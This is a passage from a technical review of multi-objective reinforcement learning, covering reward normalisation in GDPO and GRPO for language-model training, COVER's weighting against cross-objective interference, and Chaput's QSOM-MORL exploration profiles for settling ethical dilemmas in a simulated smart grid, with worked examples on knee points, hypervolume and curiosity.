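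Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group, adds the normalised rewards, and then rescales the sums across the whole batch. Before that rescaling, the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case, but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

GDPO can't distinguish every combination of rewards. When three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, every total is 1. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, so the advantages are zero under both methods, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO helps in this case.

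GDPO also stops a reward from dominating just because its values vary more, a problem with summed rewards that *Decomposer* (2026) describes. It divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation in the group, so the effective weights vary between prompts and during training. For example, if one of 16 responses is correct and eight are short enough, the standard deviations are 0.25 for correctness and 0.52 for length. With equal nominal weights, correctness counts about twice as much as length. If all 16 are short enough, length has no effect.

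In five runs on a tool-use task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted responses from 76.3% to 80.7%. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO reduced that share to 0%.

On maths problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens, GDPO mainly helped a small model keep its accuracy while writing less. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B originally solved 29.8% of problems from AIME, a difficult competition, and exceeded the limit in 91.5% of responses. GRPO reduced these figures to 23.1% and 10.8%, and GDPO to 29.4% and 6.5%. The differences were smaller with larger models, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on some tests.

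With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.5 had surprisingly little effect on the share of overlong responses under either method. The share rose clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25. The length reward is much easier to earn than the accuracy reward, so both methods nearly maximised it within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell.

Giving the length reward only to correct responses worked better. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, although the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Short wrong answers no longer earned any reward, so the model couldn't gain by sacrificing accuracy for brevity. Changes to the length weight also had more predictable effects.

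*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) replaces the weights with an order of priority. A student model learns from specialists for different rewards. For each response, it learns from the specialist for the highest-priority objective on which the response falls short. The algorithm removes any part of that specialist's correction that opposes a higher-priority specialist. In a test with two specialists and 30-billion-parameter models, the student kept all of the gains in accuracy and reasoning quality and achieved 46.9% of the gain in conciseness.

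### When the total improves but an objective gets worse

Lu and Jiang call it cross-objective interference when training improves some objectives while another deteriorates. They count a case if one objective falls from its peak by more than the usual noise and by more than 15% of its range while another improves. They tested nine existing methods and their own on three small models with MATH-500. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that deteriorated. The two Qwen2.5 models accounted for 18 of those 19 runs.

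Their explanation starts from the formula for the penalised optimum. If the penalty is strong, the policy changes only a little, and the average of reward m changes by approximately

Cov(rₘ, s)/β,

where s is the total score. The covariance is positive if responses with a high total also tend to have a high reward on objective m. If it is negative, a small improvement in the total makes objective m worse.

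Suppose a model writes long correct responses 40% of the time, short wrong ones 40% of the time and short correct ones 20% of the time. Accuracy and brevity both average 0.6. With weights of 0.3 on accuracy and 0.7 on brevity, the covariance between accuracy and the total is 0.3 × 0.24 − 0.7 × 0.16 = −0.04, so accuracy falls at first. The best policy has an accuracy of 0.57 at β = 1, but 0.70 at β = 0.2 and 0.91 at β = 0.1, because the short correct response has the highest total and its probability approaches 1 as β falls.

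In the experiments, accuracy often didn't recover. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a final accuracy of 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone, with responses averaging 505 tokens. When trained on all three objectives with equal weights, it reached only 0.359, with responses averaging 113 tokens. On a programming task, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19.

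The conciseness reward probably caused much of this. A response has to be shorter than the average so far, so the target keeps falling as responses get shorter. Training on this reward alone produced responses of about two tokens. Liu and colleagues used a fixed limit, which doesn't have this problem, and accuracy in their GDPO runs recovered after an early drop.

The covariance explanation fits some of the results. On an instruction-following task, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness fell by 0.04. But on MATH-500, the covariances were negative on fewer than 1% of prompts, yet accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang say this mismatch arises because the law describes only a single update. This isn't fully convincing, since a long decline consists of single updates. Real updates may instead differ from the ideal one, for example because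 learning from one prompt also changes the responses to others.

The objectives' gradients rarely pointed in opposite directions, so ordinary gradient conflict doesn't explain the decline either. With the same rewards and training procedure, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives on Qwen3-1.7B. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall if a model gives too little probability to the best response, but the full condition takes too much compute to check for modern models.

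Their method, COVER, raises the weight of an objective that seems to be losing ground. It works in three steps:

1. For each objective, measure the covariance between its reward and the advantages that drive the update.
2. Average this over recent batches to reduce noise.
3. If the average is below a target, increase the objective's weight in proportion to the gap. Otherwise, leave it alone.

With the highest accuracy target tested on Qwen2.5-1.5B, COVER increased the accuracy weight from 33% to 74% of the total. Final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Targets of 0.15 or less made no clear difference. COVER also reduced the decline on the programming task from 0.141 to 0.090, though this again lowered conciseness. It didn't prevent a collapse on a summarisation task, where the summaries shrank to about four tokens.

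These are trade-offs rather than improvements on every objective, so a fixed weight of 74% on accuracy might have done as well. Lu and Jiang compared COVER with its own average weights, held fixed, only on the instruction-following task. COVER followed instructions better (0.714 against 0.676) but scored lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764).

### Chebyshev scores for language models

Some developers replace the weighted sum with a Chebyshev score, which is based on the largest weighted shortfall. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) uses this score to train routers, which set how much each of several small add-on networks contributes to a response. The add-on networks stay fixed, so each new set of weights needs only a new router. The paper also smooths the score to make training easier.

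Its stated reason for using the Chebyshev score is to reach non-convex regions. However, it applies the score to average rewards, so individual responses need not be balanced. Scoring each response separately would change that, and is simpler here than in most reinforcement learning because a response is a single action, with no past reward to track. The formula for π* still holds, with the new score in place of w · r.

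The smooth Chebyshev score had mixed results in Lu and Jiang's experiments. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, its accuracy was 0.44, slightly above COVER's 0.42, but its responses were three to four times as long. On the instruction-following task, the model collapsed to single-token responses, scoring 0 for helpfulness and 1 for conciseness, while equal fixed weights achieved 0.72 and 0.90. A score that penalises the largest shortfall should rank the collapsed model far below the equal-weight model, so the collapse was a failure of training rather than a limit on which models the score can select.

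*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) describes a related problem in training that always favours the worst-performing task. The weight on that task quickly approaches 1, and the model almost stops learning the others. GRPO's training signal is also zero both when every response is wrong and when every response is right, so it can't be used to distinguish a task the model always fails from one it has mastered.

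*RVPO* (2026) penalises neglected objectives more softly, using the same logarithm of summed exponentials as the smooth Chebyshev score. It used up to 17 criteria at once, with another language model as the judge. Over five runs at each model size, its average scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, were higher than GDPO's, and its performance declined less late in training.

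## Exploration weights as a test of which actions are interesting

Most of the weights described so far help decide what the agent ends up doing, but Rémy Chaput uses them only to judge whether a newly tried action is worth remembering. A person later chooses among the remembered actions. Chaput describes the method in the doctoral thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* and in a shorter paper, *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, 2023), which names the algorithm QSOM-MORL.

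The algorithm runs on a simulated smart grid, a local electricity network in which each agent manages the energy of one building. An agent observes 11 numbers, such as the hour and the energy available in the shared grid. Its action is six numbers that control how it uses its battery, the local grid and the national grid. The four objectives represent moral values: well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability. A separate program for each value gives a reward of at most 1.

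### Perturbing a known action

An agent can't try every combination of six continuous numbers, so it stores a few actions and improves them by trial and error. With a single reward, one round of learning works like this:

1. In state s, the agent picks a stored action j and adds random noise to its six numbers.
2. It carries out this perturbed action, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′.
3. If r + γ max Q(s′, j′) is higher than Q(s, j), it moves the stored numbers of j towards the perturbed version. The maximum runs over all the stored actions j′.

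With four rewards, both sides of the comparison in the third step become vectors, and neither has to be higher than the other. Chaput makes them comparable with a vector of exploration weights, ρ. The agent keeps the change if

ρ · r + γ max ρ · Q(s′, j′) > ρ · Q(s, j).

Chaput's thesis defines an interesting action as one that would be a suitable alternative in a dilemma. The inequality is a rough test of this, because it compares the perturbed action only with the action it came from. An action can pass even if another stored action dominates it, or fail even if nothing dominates it.

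An agent with one weight vector would search only one part of the range of trade-offs. If it used the plain average, for example, it would discard any action that was much better for affordability but slightly worse on average. Chaput therefore trains several agents with different exploration weights.

### What an exploration profile contains

An exploration profile holds everything that one of these agents learns, together with its weights:

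- A state map turns the 11 observations into one of a fixed number of states.
- An action map stores the six numbers of each action. In the experiments, it holds nine actions.
- A Q-table gives a value vector for every state and action.
- The weight vector ρ determines which perturbed actions pass the test.

Both maps are self-organising maps, which store a fixed number of typical examples and match each new input to the nearest one. Because each profile learns its own maps, the same moment can be state 3 in one profile and state 1 in another. The Q-table uses the same update rule as scalarised Q-learning, with ρ determining the best next action.

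The agents learn their profiles in a separate "bootstrap" phase, in which they don't have to earn high rewards. In each state, an agent picks the stored action that it has tried least often there, breaking ties at random. Chaput explains why with an example of two actions, one with the value vector (0.8, 0.7) after many trials and the other with (1, 0.3) after a single lucky trial. If the true vector of the second action is (0.75, 0.3), the first dominates it, and asking a person to settle the apparent dilemma would waste their time.

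Choosing actions at random should also even out the number of trials eventually, but it worked less well. The standard deviation of the counts within a state averaged 2.4 with random choice and 0.4 with the least-tried rule. There is still less evidence about rarely visited states than about common ones, and no rule for choosing actions can fully correct this.

Estimates with equal counts can still differ in reliability. A profile uses the same nine actions in every state, so when a perturbed action passes the test in one state, action j changes in all of them. Its Q-values in the other states are then estimates for an older version of the action until the agent has tried the new version there.

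### Five weight vectors for four values

For m moral values, Chaput uses m + 1 profiles. One generalist gives every value the same weight, and each of the m specialists gives 0.9 to one value and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the others. With four values, each of the others gets 0.033.

Suppose the known action has the value vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and a perturbed version earns (0.9, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35). If we ignore future rewards, as Chaput does in a similar example, the known action scores 0.5 in every profile and the perturbed one scores as follows:

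| Profile | Weights | Score of the perturbed action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.488 | Fails |
| Specialist in value 1 | 0.9, 0.033, 0.033, 0.033 | 0.845 | Passes |
| Specialist in value 2, 3 or 4 | 0.9 on that value, 0.033 on the others | 0.368 | Fails |

An agent using only equal weights would have discarded an action that nearly doubles the reward on the first value. An agent using five weight profiles keeps the action under one of them, so a user who cares mostly about that value may later get to choose it.

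The small weights matter when the favoured value stays the same. In Chaput's example, the known action has rewards of (0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and the perturbed action has (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The specialist's score rises from 0.75 to 0.76, so it keeps the perturbed action. If the small weights were 0, the scores would tie and the agent would ignore an action that is better on three values and worse on none.

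Gains on the other values can offset a small loss on the favoured one, although Chaput and colleagues also write that the low weights on those other values prevent this. If the perturbed action earns (0.78, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6), the loss of 0.02 on the favoured value lowers the specialist's score by 0.018, while the three gains of 0.3 raise it by 0.03. The score rises from 0.75 to 0.762, so the action passes.

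The ratio of the weights is 27 to 1, so gains totalling more than 27 times the loss outweigh it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the three other values can gain at most 3 in total, so they cannot offset a loss greater than 3/27, or about 0.11. This limit is the same for any number of other values, because each one's weight shrinks as their number grows. The claim is therefore true only of losses above this limit.

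Accepting the small loss may well be sensible, since most people would probably prefer (0.78, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3). But the agent moves the old action towards the new one instead of keeping both. If no other stored action reaches 0.8 on the first value, a user who wants to maximise that value can no longer get 0.8.

Future rewards can also make the test too lenient early in training. Suppose an action earns 0.5 on every value at every step and γ = 0.9, so its true value is 5 on each. Halfway through training, all the estimates might still be 2. A perturbed action that earns only 0.25 then gets 0.25 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.05, which is higher than 2, so the agent accepts a change that halves the reward. Q-values in the smart grid can take a long time to settle. In the thesis's example, one reaches 6 after 5,000 steps and 11 after 10,000. Later trials may correct such mistakes, but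 Chaput doesn't report how many accepted changes were real improvements.

### From stored actions to dilemmas

After the bootstrap phase, Chaput merges the five profiles into one agent and freezes them. In each new situation, every profile finds its own matching state and looks up the value vectors of its nine actions. This gives 45 candidates. The agent then removes every candidate that another one dominates, which requires no weights.

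At first, Chaput counted a situation as a dilemma if more than one candidate action remained, since any choice would then be worse than some other on at least one value. Every situation was a dilemma under this definition. With four continuous values, an action scoring (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) doesn't dominate one scoring (0.900001, 0, 0, 0), although hardly anyone would hesitate between them.

The final definition of a dilemma uses ethical thresholds, which each user sets for each value. Since Q-values have no natural scale, the agent also learns a "theoretical" maximum for each action, which is what its Q-value would be if every reward were 1. An action's satisfaction on a value is its Q-value divided by this maximum. A Q-value of 6 means 86% satisfaction if the maximum is 7, but 55% if the maximum is 11. An action is acceptable if its satisfaction meets the user's threshold on every value,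 such as 80% on one and 75% on another. A situation is a dilemma if no action is acceptable.

Chaput and colleagues also let users combine several sets of thresholds. For example, a user could accept either at least 60% on both ecology and well-being, or at least 80% on ecology and 50% on well-being.

This definition identifies situations that would disappoint the user, and values do not always conflict in these situations. If one action dominates all the others but misses a threshold, the situation counts as a dilemma even though there is nothing to trade off. Conversely, if the thresholds are 60% and two actions achieve (95%, 65%) and (75%, 75%), the agent doesn't ask the user, because both actions are acceptable even though they represent different priorities.

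When several actions are acceptable, the agent takes the one with the highest sum of Q-values. If the theoretical maximums are equal, this is the action with (95%, 65%). Chaput correctly stresses that the exploration weights are never used to choose an action. But adding the Q-values is the same as weighting them equally, so the agent still uses a weighted sum to choose among acceptable actions.

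Chaput still considers thresholds safer than asking users for preference weights. If the thresholds are too high, the agent asks too many questions, but it doesn't take an action the user would have rejected. If they are too low, it settles conflicts the user would have wanted to decide. Chaput therefore recommends setting them too high rather than too low.

### What the user decides

In a new dilemma, the agent shortens the list of actions before showing it to the user. If two actions differ by less than 3% on all six numbers, it removes one of them. It compares what the actions do rather than their value vectors, because two quite different actions can be equally good and a person may still care which one the agent takes. The interface then shows charts of the remaining actions and their value vectors.

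The user chooses an action and defines a context by setting a lower and an upper bound for each of the 11 observations. When a later dilemma falls within these bounds, the agent repeats the chosen action without asking. A resident who feels the cold could, for example, choose comfort on winter nights and low bills at other times, which a single vector of preference weights can't express.

Chaput tried to group dilemmas automatically. One attempt treated two dilemmas as the same if all five profiles matched them to the same states. This produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps, and 55% of them occurred only once. A clustering algorithm also created far too many groups. Any automatic method has to decide which differences matter. A minute's difference at two in the morning probably doesn't, but a drop in comfort from 50% to 49% might cross a threshold that matters to a particular person.

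With user-defined bounds, the agent may repeat a user's chosen action in a situation where that action is dominated, because situations within the same bounds can match different states. Chaput's first attempt avoided this problem. When all five profiles match two situations to the same states, the agent has the same candidate actions, with the same value vectors, in both.

Because the profiles are frozen, the agent also can't adjust its stored actions if the building, the prices or the rewards change. Chaput suggests returning to the bootstrap phase occasionally. A later review, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024), classifies QSOM-MORL as user-centred but not adaptable.

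### Actions that never reach the user

The exploration weights limit which actions a user can choose, although they don't determine the final choice. Chaput acknowledges that the hand-set profiles may leave gaps, because exploring with two profiles can turn up actions in two separate areas and miss those in between.

An action that serves two values well and neglects the other two could easily fall into such a gap. Suppose each specialist already has an action worth 1 on its own value and 0.2 on the others, and the generalist has one worth 0.55 on all four. Perturbing any of these actions could produce (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which none of them dominates but all five profiles would reject. The generalist would score it 0.5, below the 0.55 of its own action. The specialists in the first two values would score it 0.847 and the other two would score it 0.153, all below the 0.92 of their own actions.

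A sixth profile with weights of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 would give the same action a score of 0.82 and every other action at most 0.56, so it would keep the action. The problem in this case is the choice of weights, not the use of a weighted sum. But covering every combination of values would take 15 profiles for four values and 255 for eight, and each extra profile adds actions for the user to compare.

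Adding more profiles doesn't help with balanced actions in non-convex regions, because no weighted sum ranks those actions first. Suppose there are two values and the best available actions are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). An agent that starts from (0.3, 0.3) will accept (0.4, 0.4) under any weights. But the generalist's equal weights don't keep it there, because if it later tries (1, 0), its score rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and it moves away from the balanced action. Each specialist also moves away when it finds the action that is best for its own value.

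Each profile stores nine actions and improves them separately, so some balanced actions may survive by chance. An action stays where it is if none of the perturbations the agent tries raises its score. But if the rewards change smoothly with the action, some small step usually does raise the score, and a series of such steps leads out of the non-convex region towards one of the extremes.

A user who cares only about averages would do better by alternating between (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the interface stores one action for each context, so it doesn't offer this directly. The user could set up separate contexts for different hours, but would have to come up with this idea alone, because the result doesn't appear among the options.

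### Values that assume a different future

The value vectors that the user sees can also be misleading. Each profile calculates them as if all later choices will follow its own weights. For the well-being specialist, this means putting well-being first from the next step onwards. But the user may choose an action from this profile now and one from the affordability specialist an hour later.

In a two-step example without discounting, rewards are written as (well-being, affordability). Action X earns (0.6, 0.6) in the first step, and action Y earns (0.5, 0.5). After either action, the agent can earn (1, 0) or (0, 1) in the second step.

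| Action now | Priority in the next step | Total | Shown to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, from the well-being specialist | Well-being | (1.6, 0.6) | Yes |
| Y, from the affordability specialist | Affordability | (0.5, 1.5) | Yes |
| X | Affordability | (0.6, 1.6) | No |

Neither of the two vectors shown dominates the other, so the user appears to face a trade-off. Someone who wants low bills would choose Y. But taking X now and putting affordability first in the next step is better on both values. The agent doesn't show this option because X is stored only in the profile that puts well-being first afterwards.

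The effect could be large in the smart grid. The reward for the current step is never more than 1, so if a Q-value is 11, at least 10 of it comes from later steps. The charts may therefore reflect how each profile would behave in future more than the action the user is choosing. The test of whether an action is acceptable uses the same Q-values, so it has the same problem.

Generalised policy improvement also combines several policies. Its guarantee of doing at least as well as each of them requires the same preference weights at every step, so it doesn't cover a user who chooses differently in each context.

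In *Apprentissage de décisions alignées sur des valeurs humaines*, a set of slides in French, Chaput (2025) reports that people who tried the system wanted to edit the proposed actions themselves. Chaput raises the closely related question of how such edits would affect the rest of a policy whose actions are optimal only if the agent follows the whole sequence, but does not answer it.

### The smart-grid experiments

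Chaput and colleagues tested the stored actions separately from the user interface. After 10,000 bootstrap steps, they drew 20 preference vectors from a uniform Dirichlet distribution. For each vector, an agent spent another 10,000 steps choosing whichever of the 45 actions had the highest weighted Q-value. The agent's score on each moral value was its average reward.

The preferences produced different behaviour. One agent had among the highest scores on well-being and affordability, about 0.8 on both, but the lowest score on equity, about 0.4. Every agent came close to a perfect score on at least one value, but all 20 scored around 0.2 on environmental sustainability.

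The hypervolume was 0.103, measured from a reference point of zero on every value. Chaput and colleagues call this low and conclude that exploration could be better. The environmental scores explain much of the low result, because hypervolume multiplies scores across the four values. If no agent scores much above 0.2 on one value, the hypervolume can't be much above 0.2, even with perfect scores on the other three. A single agent scoring 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 would achieve 0.102, almost the same as the reported figure for all 20 agents.

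The reason the environmental scores were so low is less clear. The agents may have failed to find good actions, or the simulated grid may not allow much higher scores. The random preferences probably included some that strongly favoured the environment, since one draw in eight gives it more than half the weight. Training an agent on the environmental reward alone would help show which explanation is right, but Chaput and colleagues don't report such a test.

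They also measured a sparsity of 0.023 and took this low figure as a sign that the front has no gaps. Sparsity is based on the squared distances between neighbouring solutions, so it depends only on the solutions the agents found. Two agents that differed by 0.1 on each of two values would have a sparsity of 0.02, even if every other trade-off were missing. The low sparsity shows that the 20 results lie close together, which would also happen if the profiles had explored only a small area.

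The experiment also cannot reveal most of the problems described above. The agents chose actions with weighted sums, so they would rarely have picked a balanced action from a non-convex region even if one had been available. Each agent kept the same preferences throughout, as in generalised policy improvement, so the mismatch between a profile's assumed future and the user's later choices was unlikely to cause harm.

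One author acted as the interface's user for 10,000 steps. Keeping only the Pareto front reduced the 45 candidates to between 5 and 28, averaging 16. Removing similar actions reduced them further to between 2 and 7, averaging 4. This is a manageable number to compare, so the similarity filter seems to work.

The agent asked for a decision 42 times, mostly in the first 50 steps or so and only occasionally after that. According to the thesis, the context defined at the first step covered only that step, because the simulation starts from unrealistic default values. The next two contexts covered about 400 and 800 dilemmas.

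Forty-two questions is a small number, especially because the thresholds were so high that all 10,000 steps counted as dilemmas. But the number depends heavily on how widely the user sets the bounds. A user who set every bound to its limits would face only one question, and the agent would then repeat the same action in every dilemma. The experiment didn't test whether the user would have agreed with the 9,958 choices the agent made without asking, which matters more than how often it asked.

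Chaput planned a test with three simulated users, which would have partly addressed this. One user supports the environment as long as comfort stays above a threshold, another reverses these priorities, and the third prefers low costs by day and comfort by night. The thesis describes their rules but reports no results for them.

In 2024, the group ran a questionnaire in which other people tried a mock-up of the system, setting their thresholds and then working through four situations. Chaput reports that respondents found it hard to give numbers for ethical preferences out of context. They agreed with how the system had classified a situation in 75 responses and did not in 17. Some wanted to settle dilemmas themselves because they didn't trust an automatic ethical judgement, while one said they had other things to do. These answers are useful evidence about whether people want to be asked,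 but not about whether the five profiles offer them the right actions.

### Later work by the group

Chaput's publication list at the LIRIS laboratory (*Rémy Chaput*) includes no later paper devoted to exploration profiles. The group's closest work since then drops the bootstrap phase. In *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026) study agents that must perform well from the start while the user's preferences keep changing. They argue that learning a set of policies first and then letting the user choose doesn't suit this situation.

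They also move from weighted sums to non-linear scores. In one of their examples, a passenger wants a self-driving car to put comfort before speed, but may care only about speed in an emergency.

Their method divides the range of possible results into a grid and calculates the user's average score in each cell. With two objectives and three divisions on each, this gives nine numbers between 0 and 1. The program multiplies some of the neural network's parameters by these numbers. The agent therefore uses similar parts of the network for similar preferences, so what it learns for one can help with another.

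Deschamps and colleagues trained agents on a sequence of random preferences, 3 for Deep Sea Treasure and 20 for Four-Room and Fruit Tree, and then tested them on a larger random set. All the agents used EUPG, an algorithm that scores each episode separately. The table shows the final average scores, where higher is better:

| Task | EUPG alone | Best of two earlier additions | With the new method |
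|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 0.420 | Not tested | 0.460 |
| Four-Room | 0.514 | 0.638 | 0.768 |
| Minecart | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.871 |
| Fruit Tree | 0.269 | 0.380 | 0.270 |

The method helped most on Four-Room and hardly at all on Fruit Tree, where every agent adopted a single behaviour early and kept it.

This approach needs no exploration weights, because the user's current preference guides the search directly. But it gives up the main advantage of QSOM-MORL, that people can choose between concrete actions. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that someone still has to supply the current preference from outside. In 2023, Chaput and colleagues rejected preference weights partly because ordinary users wouldn't understand them, and a non-linear score is usually harder to specify than four weights.

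Timon Deschamps's doctoral thesis continues this work. According to the summary in LIRIS's *Thesis of Timon Deschamps*, it includes a smart grid case study that illustrates how hard it is to evaluate ethical alignment. It also presents a more compact method for users who care about every single outcome. This method scales quadratically with the number of objectives, whereas some existing methods scale exponentially.

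Chaput's own recent projects focus on the rewards. LIRIS's *ECIÉA* describes a project for 2026 and 2027 that builds reward functions from arguments for and against an action, so that people who aren't AI experts can help design them and understand the resulting behaviour. *Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, 2026) presents the project's test environment, a grid of garden plots where agents earn money, reduce pollution and maintain biodiversity. Roses sell for 10 but absorb no pollution until they are fully grown, while daisies sell for 2 and absorb a little from the start.

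A small, non-random version of this garden could be a good place to test exploration weights, because researchers could work out the true Pareto front and count the trade-offs that each set of profiles misses. They would first have to change how the agents explore, since planting a rose is a discrete action and can't be perturbed by a few per cent.

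## Other measures of an interesting trade-off

With exploration weights, an agent treats an action as interesting if it raises a weighted score. Other definitions rely on the shape of the Pareto front, a user's targets or how unusual a solution is. Most don't need weights for the objectives, but all require the designer to make other choices.

These measures can give different results. For example, suppose a heating system has five Pareto-optimal settings, whose scores for comfort and savings are A (0, 10), B (4, 9), C (7, 7), D (9, 3) and E (10, 0).

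### Knee points

*Finding knees in multi-objective optimization* (Branke, Deb and colleagues, 2004) argues that the most interesting solutions are those where a small gain on one objective would cause a large loss on another, and calls them knees. In the example, C is a knee because moving to B gains 2 points of savings but loses 3 of comfort, and moving to D gains 2 points of comfort but loses 4 of savings.

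C is the only setting from which every move loses more than it gains. This means that C has the highest total score, 14, so the test is an equally weighted sum. If the designer measures savings in units a tenth of the size, A becomes (0, 100) and has the highest total instead.

*Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp, 2026) describes a definition that avoids this problem. The knee is the attainable point farthest beyond the straight line (or plane, for three objectives) through the solutions that are best on each objective. Here the line runs from A to E, and B, C and D lie 2.1, 2.8 and 1.4 beyond it, so C is the knee again. Changing the units tilts the line along with the front, so C stays the knee. This definition is also a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the slope of the line.

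A knee of this kind can't lie in a non-convex region, so Deep Sea Treasure has none. But if we rescale both objectives to run from 0 to 1 and compare each treasure only with its neighbours, the treasure worth 16 counts as a knee. The next richer treasure is worth only 8 more and takes four more steps, while the next poorer one is worth half as much and saves only one step.

The line depends on the two most extreme solutions, which can be a problem. Suppose the heating system has a sixth setting, F, which heats every room all day and scores (11, −20). Few people would choose F over E, since it gains 1 point of comfort but loses 20 points of savings. However, the line from A to F is much steeper than the old one, and the point farthest beyond it is D instead of C.

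Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp therefore replace the extremes with more moderate solutions. Their algorithm first finds the best solution for each objective and uses these solutions to put the objectives on a common scale. It then optimises each objective again with a small weight on the others, to avoid solutions that lose a lot on one objective for a tiny gain on another. The designer sets this weight by choosing an angle, and so has to decide which exchange rates are too extreme. At 10 degrees, a value they use in their tests, the main objective counts 5.7 times as much as the other. In the heating example, this replaces F with E and A with B, and C becomes the knee again. At 1 degree the ratio is 57, so the algorithm keeps A and F, and the knee is still D.

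They consider solutions near the extremes to be of limited interest because a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on another. This sounds almost identical to Branke and colleagues' reason for finding knees interesting, but there the poor trades are the moves away from the solution, as at C. At A, the poor trade is the move to it, since going from B to A gains 1 point of savings and loses 4 of comfort.

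### Regions around a user's target

Users can also say what results they want, and the program can concentrate its search on that region. If the target is (8, 8), C is 1.4 away, B is 4.1 and D is 5.1, so only C is within a radius of 2. The user could instead set minimum scores, such as 6 for comfort and 2 for savings, which leave C and D. Chaput's ethical thresholds also define a region by minimum scores, but the agent applies them only after it has finished exploring.

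A user who asks for high scores may get no result, since no setting scores at least 8 on both objectives. A low target can also cause problems if the program ranks settings by their plain distance from it. With a target of (4, 6), B is slightly closer than C, though both exceed the target, and a setting that scored exactly (4, 6) would rank as perfect despite being worse than both.

*Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* suggests that showing people what the agent has learned could help them choose thresholds. It also warns that people could then lower their expectations too far and settle for what the agent can do.

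A program can also learn from someone's choices what they find interesting, and use this to guide its exploration. Suppose a resident prefers C to A and C to E. If their preferences follow a weighted sum, the first choice means their weight on comfort is above 0.3, and the second means it is below 0.7. A and E can't be the best setting for any weight in this range, so the program could stop exploring near them. But the assumption may be wrong. The same resident might want E on the day they bring a new baby home, and a program that had stopped looking for very warm settings might have nothing suitable to offer.

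### The volume that a solution adds

Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define the hypervolume contribution of a solution p to a set S as

H(S ∪ {p}) − H(S \ {p}),

where H is the hypervolume. This is the volume the set would lose without p. With two objectives, it is the area of a rectangle. C has 3 more points of comfort than B and 4 more points of savings than D, so it contributes 12. The ends of the front have a neighbour on only one side, so the poor point determines the other side of their rectangles:

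| Setting | Contribution, poor point (−1, −1) | Contribution, poor point (−20, −20) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| C | 12 | 12 |
| D | 6 | 6 |
| E | 1 | 20 |

Moving the poor point away makes the ends look more interesting than the knee. *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (2021) notes the same effect for three objectives. The shortlist of three settings with the largest hypervolume is B, C and D with the near poor point, and A, C and E with the far one.

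*Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator* proves that on some fronts, the set with the largest volume never includes both ends, however far away the poor point is. The curve 1 − x² from earlier is an example. A step of 0.01 to the right from its left end, (0, 1), lowers the second objective by only 0.0001. For any poor point, a small enough step to the right adds volume, so the best set always starts slightly to the right of (0, 1).

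Near-duplicates cause a different problem, because each reduces the other's contribution. If the system finds a setting C′ worth (7.1, 6.9), C's contribution falls from 12 to 0.3, and C′ contributes only 0.39. A program that removed every setting contributing less than 1 would delete both and lose 12.39. It should instead remove one setting at a time and recalculate the contributions each time.

### Novelty and curiosity

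Novelty measures how far a result is from those already found, for example by its distance from the nearest one. Among the five settings, A is the most novel because its nearest neighbour, B, is 4.1 away, while D and E are only 3.2 apart. But a faulty setting with value (0, 0) would be far more novel, at 9.5 from its nearest neighbour, even though all five settings dominate it. An agent that looks only for novelty can therefore spend much of its time finding results that are new but bad.

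Curiosity rewards an agent for learning, for instance by giving it a bonus in situations it has rarely visited or whose value is uncertain. The usual method multiplies this bonus by a weight and adds it to the ordinary reward. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) points out two problems with this. The bonus shrinks as the agent learns, so the target for the Q-values keeps changing. Old bonuses also remain in the Q-values, so the agent can't just stop exploring and use what it knows.

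Their solution is to make exploration an objective of its own. The agent learns Q from the ordinary rewards and a separate value, U, from the exploration rewards. It then takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + κU(s, a).

The designer can change κ at any time, and setting it to 0 immediately gives the best behaviour learned so far. Morere and Ramos tested this on a task in which a taxi has to pick up a passenger and earns a reward only at the destination. Exploration stopped once the agent had passed five tests in a row, which took an average of 111 episodes for agents with separate values and 242 for agents with added bonuses. Afterwards, the agents with separate values had an average return of 0.08, compared with −33 for the other group, whose Q-values still contained old bonuses.

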